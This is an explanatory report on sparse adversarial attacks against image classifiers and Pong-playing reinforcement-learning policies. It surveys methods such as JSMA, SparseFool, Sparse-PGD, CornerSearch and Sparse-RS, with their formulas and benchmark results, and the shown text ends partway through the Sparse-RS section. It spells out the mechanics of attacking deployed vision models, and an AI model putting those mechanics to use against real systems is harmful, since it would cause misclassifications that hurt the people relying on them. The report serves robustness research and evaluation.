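# Sparse and imperceptible adversarial attacks on image classifiers and on reinforcement learning policies

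## Classifiers, policies and the limits placed on an attacker

An adversarial attack is a deliberate and usually small change to the input of a machine learning model that makes the model's output wrong. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A smaller body of work concerns policies trained by reinforcement learning, which take an observation, such as a video game screen, and return an action. In both cases the attacker changes only the input values and leaves the trained model, called the victim, unchanged.

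Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made hard-to-see changes to photographs that a leading classifier of the time had labelled correctly, and the classifier then labelled pictures of other things "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still labelled correctly. Changes computed for a particular classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and an attack is a search for a direction that causes an error.

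### Stating the attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1; f(x) for the label the classifier gives it; and δ for the change. One way to state the attacker's problem is to ask for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The bars stand for some measure of size. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is a valid picture.

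The other way is to fix a budget ε in advance and ask for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here y is the correct label and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its account of both attack and defence on this version. This version does not guarantee a successful attack, because even the worst change within the budget may not change the label the classifier assigns.

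*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, calls the two families minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks. Results from both can be placed on a curve of robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack, against the budget ε. A minimum-norm attack returns one distance per image, and these distances are enough to draw the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget run gives a single point. If one paper reports a median distance and another reports a success rate at ten pixels, they describe different points on the curve, and readers can't tell which attack was better without the rest of it.

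*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that finding the smallest change that fools a neural network is a non-convex, NP-hard problem. Exact methods take too much computation to run on large, normally trained networks. Practical attacks only approximate the minimum, and the same paper found that they sometimes overestimate it drastically. A published minimum is therefore an upper bound, and a better search may find a smaller change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave the standard example of weak attacks making a model look robust. A training method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their own attacks succeeded on every image they tried.

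### Four measures of size

The measures in common use belong to one family, the Lp norms:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

L0 and L-infinity are the two ends of it, and each measure leaves the attacker a different kind of freedom.

- L0 is the number of entries that differ. (It is not a true norm, since doubling a change leaves the count alone.) For colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, and Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, do the same. An L0 limit caps how many pixels the attacker touches and leaves open what happens to each of them. Croce and Hein compare it to dead pixels in a camera, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield.
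- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker has a fixed total to spend and may spread it thinly or put it all in a few places.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance. Squaring makes one large change expensive and many tiny ones cheap.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single entry. Every pixel may move, but none by more than the limit. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image.

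A sparse attack changes few pixels, but a viewer may still notice the changes. A change is imperceptible if a human viewer does not notice it. Papers usually approximate imperceptibility with a distance formula and seldom test it on people. Carlini and Wagner state that no distance formula matches human perception perfectly, and some later attacks replace the Lp norms with formulas closer to human vision.

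### An example with six features

Linear classifiers are simple enough to attack exactly. They are also fairly representative, since *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that they share the vulnerability to adversarial examples that people had blamed on deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already reduced three linear digit classifiers to 0% accuracy with average distortions between 0.06 and 0.14 per pixel.

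In a small example, a classifier has six input features and two classes. Its margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The weights are 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −1.8. Every feature starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1, so the initial margin is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. Lowering a feature lowers the margin by the change in the feature times its weight, so the attacker needs changes that lower the margin by more than 1.2 in total.

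Under L-infinity, the best attack lowers every feature equally. The weights add up to 6, so each feature must fall by 1.2 / 6 = 0.2. Under L2, the best attack lowers each feature in proportion to its weight. The squared weights add up to 7.5, whose square root is about 2.74, so the L2 size of the change is 1.2 / 2.74, or about 0.44. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives both rules, which divide the margin by the sum of absolute weights for L-infinity and by the L2 norm of the weights for L2. It then applies them to deep networks by treating the network as linear near the current input, taking a step, and repeating.

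L0 counts the features changed, and changing one is not enough here. The first feature can fall by at most 0.5, which takes off 1.0 and leaves 0.2. Lowering any other feature as well, for instance the second by 0.2, removes the remainder, so the smallest L0 count is 2.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 off every feature | 6 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| In proportion to the weights | 6 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
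| 0.5 off the first, 0.2 off the second | 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Each row is the best available under one measure and mediocre or bad under another. The sparse change is also the best under L1, which is why attackers often use L1 as a stand-in for the L0 count. But it pushes one feature to the limit of its allowed range, [0, 1]. Without that limit, the attacker could succeed by lowering only the first feature by 0.6, for an L0 count of 1.

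The fixed-budget version gives the same answers by measuring how far an attacker can lower the margin within a given limit. An attacker allowed to change each feature by 0.1 can lower the margin only to 0.6, so the label stays the same. With 0.25 per feature, the margin falls to −0.3 and the label changes. If the limit is instead on the number of features, changing one lowers the margin only to 0.2 and the attack fails, but changing two is enough.

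If we repeat the six weights a thousand times, giving 6,000 features, and adjust the constant to keep the margin at 1.2, the L-infinity answer drops from 0.2 to 0.0002 because every feature contributes to the change. The L0 answer is still 2. Real networks are not linear, but this arithmetic suggests why changes spread over a whole image can be so faint, while a sparse attack has to find particular pixels that strongly affect the output.

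### What the attacker knows and wants

How an attacker searches for those pixels depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the model. In practice, such an attacker can compute gradients, the rates at which the model's scores change as each input value changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know a network's architecture but not its parameters.

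White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but researchers make it to test the model against the worst case. They also make it because an attacker without this access can train a substitute model, attack that, and often succeed in using the result against the victim. Some papers call this approach black-box as well, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the attacker queried the victim.

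An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. The result can depend heavily on t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random. Trying every wrong class and keeping the easiest amounts to a slow untargeted attack. The six-feature example has only two classes, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same there.

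### A policy that plays Pong

Pong is Atari's version of table tennis. Each side moves a paddle up and down and scores when the other misses the ball. Reinforcement learning treats such a game as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward at each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In Pong, the state is whatever the game program holds in memory, including the ball's position and direction. The actions are joystick moves, and the reward is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise.

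A policy is a function from observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Training aims at a high return, the sum of rewards to the end of the episode (here, one game), usually discounted so that later rewards count for less:

R_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a point won 50 steps from now adds about 0.6 to the return. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return after taking that action and following the policy from then on. In Pong, the Q-value of "up" is the expected return if the paddle moves up now and the policy chooses every move after that.

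The policy receives only the screen, not the full state of the game, and a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore gave the network the last four frames together. They converted each 210 by 160 colour screen to grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. This method became standard, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still teaches it. In the version described in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the policy chooses an action on every fourth screen and the game repeats that action in between, so a stack of four frames spans 16 screens, about a quarter of a second of play.

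These details affect how one counts the pixels an attack changes. A frame has 7,056 pixels and the stack has 28,224. Pixels altered before a frame enters the stack stay in the network's input for four decisions in a row, while pixels altered in the finished stack just before a decision affect only that decision. "Ten pixels in one frame" can describe either attack.

Three training methods recur in the experiments:

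- DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, outputs one Q-value per action, and its policy takes the action with the highest.
- A3C, asynchronous advantage actor-critic, trains a network that outputs action probabilities alongside an estimate of how good each state is, using several copies of the game in parallel.
- PPO, proximal policy optimisation, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, groups with the policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, also trains action probabilities directly but holds back how far each update can move them.

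Many methods for attacking classifiers also work on policies, with actions in place of classes. Nobody has labelled each Pong screen with the right move, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, assume that the trained policy plays well and treat its preferred action as correct. They also tried to match budgets across measures. If each of d entries may change by up to ε, the corresponding L2 limit is ε√d and the L1 limit is εd. For the Atari input with ε = 0.001, these limits are 0.168 and about 28. Changes within matched budgets can still look very different. A change of 0.001 per entry is less than one step of an 8-bit image, while an L1 total of 28 is enough to turn 28 black pixels fully white. In one of their Pong examples, the L1 attack added a false ball below the real one, and the policy lost the point.

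For a policy, a budget may cap the number of pixels changed per frame, the size of the change per frame, or the number of frames attacked. The attack rate is the share of an episode's frames that the attacker alters. The timing of an attack matters because each action changes what the policy observes next, as Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) stress in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

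All of these are observation attacks, which change the policy's input but not the true state of the game. The false ball appeared only in the input, while the real ball stayed on its course. NIST categorizes these attacks, along with those on classifiers, as evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, is outside the scope of this report.

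## Using gradients to choose which few pixels to change

In a sparse attack, the attacker chooses which pixels to change and what values to give them. A white-box attacker can use the gradient for both choices, but while it works fairly well for setting values, it is often a poor way to choose pixels. Much of the research on gradient-based sparse attacks is about working around this weakness.

### Why the count is hard to minimise

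For a linear classifier, choosing the pixels is easy. In the six-feature example, the attacker multiplies each weight by the distance its feature can still move, sorts the products, and changes the features in that order until the margin is negative. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats this against each rival class and picks the one that requires the fewest changes.

In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so there is no fixed list of the best pixels to change. Trying every set of pixels is infeasible. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels, so there are about 3 × 10^23 ways to choose ten of the 1,024 pixels.

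A shortcut that always works is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Set cover is one of these. Suppose a shop sells tools only in bundles, and a customer wants every tool on a list while buying as few bundles as possible. A small classifier can turn the customer's problem into an attacker's problem. It has one input per bundle, all starting at 0, and one hidden unit per tool, with the output

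h_j = max(0, 1 − the sum of the inputs for bundles that contain tool j)

The margin is the sum of the h_j, minus ½. Raising a bundle's input to 1 sets the units for all its tools to 0. While any tool is missing, its unit still outputs 1, so the margin is at least ½. Once the chosen bundles contain every tool, the margin is −½ and the label changes. The smallest number of inputs that changes the label is therefore the smallest number of bundles that together contain every tool. A fast exact L0 attack would thus solve set cover quickly.

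Ranking inputs by gradient can fail on the same network. Suppose there are six tools and three bundles, which contain tools {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. The initial gradient ranks the first bundle highest because its input acts on four units, while each of the others acts on three. An attacker who takes the first bundle still needs the other two to get tools 5 and 6, which makes three changes, although the two smaller bundles alone would have been enough.

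NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case, and a trained image classifier may be much kinder than this one.

Pixels can also interact in the opposite way, so that each looks useless alone. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a tiny network on the logical AND of two inputs, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. They found that the derivative is small whenever either input is close to 0. When both inputs are 0, the gradient is therefore small for both, even though changing both to 1 would flip the output.

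A third difficulty has nothing to do with interaction. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting error. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to one pixel's colour values, v the change to that pixel, and Δm the true change in the margin. Then

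|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2

where C is the number of colour channels, usually 3, and λ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel moves. If the predicted effect g·v is smaller than the right-hand side, even its sign is uncertain. For a change of 8/255 per colour value, the predicted effect is about 32 times smaller than for a full change, but the error bound is about 1,000 times smaller. This is why gradients serve L-infinity attacks so much better.

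The same paper measures how accurate the predictions are in practice by stopping a sparse search before step 1,000 and comparing the predicted effect of adding each pixel with the true one. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attacks, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. On two of the ImageNet models, the top 0.1% of pixels in the gradient ranking were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

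Interaction between pixels was a smaller problem at those points. The effect of swapping one pixel for another was close to the sum of the two separate effects, with a correlation of at least 0.95, so most of the error seems to come from the size of each single change. The gradient's sign was more reliable than its size. Setting each colour value to either end of its range gives eight extreme colours per pixel, and choosing by sign gave the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance.

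### Adding pixels one pair at a time, or taking them away

Papernot and colleagues built the first widely used sparse attack directly on the gradient ranking. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, takes its name from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel. It is a targeted attack, so the attacker wants pixels that raise the output for a class t and lower the outputs for the rest. For each pair of pixels p and q, the attack computes

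α = ∂F_t/∂x_p + ∂F_t/∂x_q

β = the same sum of derivatives, added up over all classes other than t

The attack picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. It sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the candidates, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the classifier outputs t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

The attack uses pairs because too few single pixels meet both conditions. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, so it fails the second condition. Another has derivatives of −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Adding the two pixels' derivatives gives α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions.

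The original experiments used LeNet, an early convolutional network, and MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The attack reached its target class in 97.1% of over 270,000 attempts. When it succeeded, it changed a mean of 32 of the 784 pixels. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

JSMA uses the derivative to predict the effect of moving a pixel from one end of the brightness range to the other, where the error bound is loosest. It also never reverses a change. Its pair search scales badly, from about 307,000 pairs of pixels in an MNIST image to about 1.26 billion in a 224 by 224 ImageNet image.

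Carlini and Wagner work in the other direction. They start with every pixel free to change and remove pixels one after another. They note that the L0 count is not differentiable and is therefore ill-suited to gradient descent, so their L0 attack calls their L2 attack repeatedly. For a target class t, the L2 attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0)

where the Z_i are the class scores. The first term keeps the change small, and the second is zero once the target class has the highest score. To keep x′ a valid image, they write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and let the optimiser adjust w. A binary search finds the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds.

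The L0 attack then runs as a loop:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free.
2. Estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient of the second term.
3. Reset the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last successful image.

Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting set of pixels as minimal but possibly not minimum, meaning that the loop cannot shrink it further but a quite different, smaller set may exist. The attack's main weakness is that it uses L2 to judge pixels. An L2 solution makes many modest changes, and a pixel's contribution to it may be a poor guide to the effect of turning that pixel fully black or white. Once the attack freezes such a pixel, it never tries changing it again. The loop is also slow because each removal requires another run of the optimiser.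 Even so, Carlini and Wagner report that theirs was the first published attack to cause targeted L0 misclassification on ImageNet.

### Replacing the count with a sum

Both of these attacks use a greedy search to minimise the L0 count. Another approach is to minimise something easier, usually L1, the sum of the absolute changes, in the hope that few pixels change as a result.

For a single feature, the count of changed features jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the feature moves and then stays flat, so its gradient doesn't show which features to change. L1 instead grows in proportion to the size of the change. For changes between −1 and 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count, and standard optimisers handle convex functions well. L1 also depends only on the total size of the changes, however they are spread, so the attacker can concentrate them on the features with the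 largest weights. On a linear classifier, an L1 attacker pushes the feature with the largest weight to its limit, then the next one, and so on, leaving at most one feature partly moved.

SparseFool, which Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2019, applies this rule to deep networks:

1. Use DeepFool, the earlier L2 method, to find a nearby point x_B on the decision boundary.
2. Compute the difference w between the gradients of the two competing class scores at x_B. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary, and the attack treats the boundary as a flat surface with that orientation.
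3. Find the change r with the smallest L1 size that reaches this surface, subject to w·(x + r) = w·x_B and to every value staying between 0 and 1. The solution is to move the features in order of |w_i|, as in the linear case.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new image.

Each round needs only a handful of gradient computations, so the attack is fast. The flat surface approximates the boundary well near x_B, but the L1 solution moves a few features by large amounts and may land far from x_B, where the boundary may have curved away from the surface. Each further round uses a new surface and may bring in new pixels. In his thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) reports a qualitative link between the pixels the attack changes and the meaningful parts of the picture.

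Croce and Hein compared the three attacks in 2019. They used a network design called Network in Network and the first 1,000 test images of each data set.

| Attack | MNIST, median pixels | MNIST, success | CIFAR-10, median pixels | CIFAR-10, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 46 | 99.6% | 47 | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 44 | 87.9% | 11 | 100% |
| SparseFool | 12 | 100% | 12 | 100% |

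JSMA was clearly obsolete by then. The other two attacks were almost level on CIFAR-10, so it is less clear which was better. The 87.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack is odd given the 100% they reported, but the gap may reflect settings more than the method, since Croce and Hein used a library implementation. All three compare poorly with Croce and Hein's own query-based attack, which uses no gradients and needed medians of 7 and 2 pixels.

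On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, SparseFool changed a median of 101 of an image's 50,176 pixels when attacking a ResNet-50, while the query-based attack changed a median of 50. But SparseFool succeeded on every image, compared with 93% for the query-based attack, and was about 55 times faster.

### When a small sum is spread over many pixels

Croce and Hein point out that SparseFool is really an L1 attack. Even for a linear classifier, minimizing the L1 norm can select different features from minimizing the L0 norm. For L1, features are ranked by weight, whereas for L0 they are ranked by weight times how far they can change. The two rankings agreed in the six-feature example because every feature could change by the same amount.

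Suppose instead that the margin is 1.2. One feature has a weight of 2 and can move by 0.9. A hundred others have a weight of 3 but are almost black, so each can move by only 0.004. Moving the first feature by 0.6 reduces the margin to zero, with an L0 count of 1 and an L1 total of 0.6. Moving all hundred of the others to their limits also reduces it to zero, with an L1 total of 0.4. The L1 attacker therefore chooses the second option and changes a hundred features, although changing one would be enough.

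A fixed-budget L1 attack has even less reason to be sparse, since any change within the budget is allowed and nothing rewards a low count. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much such attacks depend on a few large changes. They took three established L1 attacks, kept the total budget, and added a cap on the change to any single colour value. They measured the spread of a perturbation by its effective support:

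S = (‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂)²

If n values change by equal amounts, S is n. If one change dwarfs the rest, S is close to 1.

Across 18 combinations of attack, data set and ordinarily trained model, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of 32/255 or tighter, while the median effective support nearly tripled. Support also rose when the L1 total was held equal. With that total matched image by image on an ImageNet ResNet-50, one attack had a median effective support of about 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. Both kinds of perturbation fooled the classifier in nearly all the matched cases, so the L1 total is a very poor guide to how many values an attacker has changed.

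An attack has to enforce the cap while it searches. On a CIFAR-10 network, one attack succeeded only 3.8% of the time when its finished perturbations were clipped to the cap, compared with about 92% when it enforced the cap from the start. These attacks are also far from optimal. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many solutions.

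Results varied more for adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images. For one such model on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, an attack kept 95% of its success only without a cap. A second attack on the same ImageNet model kept 95% of its success with a cap as strict as 4/255.

The Lp formula also allows values of p between the usual ones. On a linear classifier, for p above 1 and with no pixel at its limit, the size of the best change to each feature is proportional to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)). If one feature has twice the weight of another, its change is twice as large at p = 2, about ten times as large at p = 1.3, and about 10^30 times as large at p = 1.01. Every feature with a non-zero weight changes for any p above 1, but near p = 1 most of the changes are too small to matter.

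Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, ran this experiment on nine image classifiers and four data sets. For every p from 1 to 2 they chose the budget that cut the model's accuracy to a third, so that they compared equally damaging attacks. They scored sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use for the concentration of wealth, and with the Hoyer measure:

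(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

N is the number of values in the image. The middle ratio is the square root of the effective support, so the two studies measure the same thing on this point.

Both scores peaked near p = 1.3, and on adversarially trained models this peak was the overall maximum. One would expect the maximum at p = 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute the unexpected result mainly to a change of algorithm, because they had to use one attack at p = 1 and a different one above it. On most models, the attack used at p = 1 changed more pixels than the other attack did at p = 1.01. (One sentence of the paper states the reverse, but the rest of it supports this reading.) The dip at p = 1 is therefore better evidence about a particular optimiser than about the L1 norm.

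These scores also differ from the L0 count. If one value in a list of 1,024 changes by 1 and all the others change by 0.001, the L0 count is 1,024 and the effective support is about 4. Duhme and colleagues accept this because they consider such tiny changes invisible, but the scores are the wrong measure for an attacker who can change only a few pixels.

When they did count pixels, attacks with p close to 1 altered almost the entire image on adversarially trained models. They conclude that adversarial training helps particularly against sparse attacks. Part of the effect may come from the budgets. An attack on a more resistant model needs a larger L1 total before the model's accuracy falls to a third, and since no value can change by more than 1, a larger total eventually has to be spread over more pixels.

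### Keeping the pixel limit and relaxing the search

An attacker with a fixed allowance of k pixels can avoid the L1 detour. Croce and Hein adapted projected gradient descent, the standard fixed-budget method, into an attack called PGD0. Each iteration first takes a gradient step on every pixel at once and then cuts the result back to k pixels:

z = x_current + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x_next = P_k(z)

The projection P_k returns the valid image closest to z that differs from the original in at most k pixels. Although the set of such images is not convex, this step has an exact and cheap solution. For each pixel, clip the proposed value to the range from 0 to 1 and compute the gain

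φ = (proposed value − original value)² − (proposed value − clipped value)²

summed over the colour channels. Then keep the k pixels with the largest gains and restore the rest. A grey pixel that starts at 0.9 and goes to 1.5 has a gain of 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, while one that goes from 0.3 to 0.7 has a gain of 0.16. The second pixel wins because it had more room to move.

The projection finds the closest image with at most k changed pixels, which is not necessarily the most damaging one. It keeps the pixels that the gradient moved furthest, so PGD0 relies on a ranking that single-pixel measurements show to be unreliable. It also favours pixels already in the set, because they keep their accumulated change between iterations, while any other pixel starts from its original value each time and has to exceed their change in a single step.

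In the 2019 tests, with 20 iterations and 10 random restarts, PGD0 beat SparseFool on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But on the nine-class ImageNet with 100 pixels, PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of images and SparseFool on 49.4%.

Sigma-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues published in 2025, returns to the minimum-norm problem with a smooth substitute that is much closer to the count than L1 is:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

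With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, almost a full count, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack follows the gradient of this sum combined with a loss that pushes towards misclassification. It also sets every change below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold while the image fools the classifier and lowering it otherwise.

L1 pushes every change towards zero with the same force. The sigma-zero formula has a slope of about 20 at a change of 0.02 and about 0.02 at a change of 0.5, so it removes small changes and leaves large ones almost alone. This is its advantage over L1, but it also means the formula does little to reduce a large change to a useless pixel. The formula is not convex, and an early choice of pixels can persist.

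Sparse-PGD, the most elaborate of these attacks, separates the two decisions completely. It writes the perturbation as δ = m · p, pixel by pixel, where p holds the new colour changes for all pixels and m is a mask with k ones and zeros elsewhere. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, the attack stores a real-valued score for every pixel and derives the mask from the k highest scores. One iteration goes as follows:

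1. Take a gradient step on the colour changes p and clip them to the valid range.
2. Take a gradient step on the scores, as if the mask were a smooth function of them.
3. Rebuild the mask from the k highest scores.
4. If progress has stalled, draw new scores at random.

A pixel outside the mask keeps its score between iterations, so the score can build up over several iterations until the pixel is selected, which PGD0 does not allow. The projected version of the attack updates the colours of only the k selected pixels, while the unprojected version also updates the other pixels, so that they already have suitable colours if they are selected later.

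The relaxation in step 2 treats a pixel as if it could be partly selected. The gradient for a score estimates the effect of selecting slightly more of a pixel, but the mask can only switch the whole pixel on or off, so the gradient can mislead. Sparse-PGD has no way to correct this, because it continues to the next iteration whether or not the loss has improved.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls Sparse-PGD the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget. With 20 pixels on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, PGD0 and sigma-zero failed to break 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as a combination of Sparse-PGD and random search. Sigma-zero is at a disadvantage under a fixed budget because it is a minimum-norm attack, but with 50 pixels it broke more images than either version of Sparse-PGD on two of five ImageNet models.

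Sparse-PGD did worst on two CIFAR-10 networks trained against it. On both, ranking pixels by gradient put them in roughly the wrong order. The better version of Sparse-PGD left 75% of images correctly classified on one network and 80.5% on the other, while a random search that ignored the gradient left 35% and 61%.

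## Searching for few pixels by querying the model

Sparse-RS, a random search, changes some pixels, runs the classifier and looks at the scores. The attacker needs only query access and doesn't have to predict the effect of a full pixel change, since each query measures it. The drawback is that the search needs many queries, because each one tests a single candidate image, while a gradient gives an estimate, however poor, for every pixel at once.

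### From one pixel to several

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, took sparsity to its limit. Each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion ways to change one pixel. They searched this space with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidates and improves it through many small contests. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the procedure:

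1. Create 400 candidates, each a list of five numbers: two coordinates and the red, green and blue values.
2. Make a child for each candidate by modifying its numbers. In standard differential evolution, the child is one candidate plus a multiple of the difference between two others.
3. Query the classifier with each child, and let it replace its parent if it does more to lower the probability of the correct class.
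4. Repeat, and use the best survivor.

The differences in step 2 are large when the candidates are scattered and get smaller as the candidates converge on a few promising pixels, so the search narrows by itself. Each generation requires 400 queries.

Su and colleagues reported that changing one pixel could move 68.36% of the test images in Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10, and 16.04% of those in ImageNet, to at least one wrong class. The success rate depends heavily on the dataset. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists untargeted success rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on the Kaggle images but only 23% to 35% on the original CIFAR-10. The rate also depends on which images are counted. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reused the same search settings but counted only images the classifier had first labelled correctly, since an image that is already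 misclassified needs no attack. One pixel is therefore enough for a minority of ordinary images, and a sparse attacker usually needs to change several.

CornerSearch, the query-based attack that Croce and Hein compared with SparseFool, gets to several pixels by first testing every pixel alone. It tries only the eight extreme colours, which leaves 8,192 one-pixel changes on a CIFAR-10 image, few enough to query them all. If none changes the label, the attack ranks them by how far each one raised a wrong class relative to the correct class, with a separate ranking for every wrong class and one for whichever wrong class is highest. It then draws random combinations of k changes from the top N of a ranking, choosing the change at rank i with probability

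P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the top-ranked change is 199 times as likely to be picked as the last. The attack tries 1,000 combinations per ranking for k = 2 pixels, then for k = 3, and so on up to k = 50.

The attack chooses each combination independently of the earlier ones, so an unlucky early choice cannot leave the search stuck, and the classifier can process the candidates in large batches. But a combination that almost worked does not guide later choices. When the attack fails on a CIFAR-10 image, it has used nearly 500,000 queries. On an ImageNet image, the one-pixel tests alone take about 400,000.

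The results justified the computation at the time. On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 3 for Pointwise, the best earlier black-box attack. On the nine-class ImageNet with 100 pixels allowed, it succeeded on 64.0% of images, well ahead of SparseFool and PGD0. CornerSearch measures the exact effect of fully changing a pixel, but only on the original image. Like the gradient methods, it therefore ranks two pixels low if they work only together.

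### Random swaps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, made each trial build on the best one so far. For a limit of k pixels, their attack works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Take some of them out, restoring their original colours, and put the same number of new random pixels in, again with random extreme colours.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the swap if the loss falls and undo it otherwise.
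4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

For untargeted attacks on ordinary models, the loss is the margin. The number of pixels per swap starts high and shrinks on a fixed schedule, so the search makes coarse changes first and fine ones later. Every candidate is built with exactly k changed pixels, the full allowance, so it always satisfies the L0 constraint, which is awkward for gradient descent.

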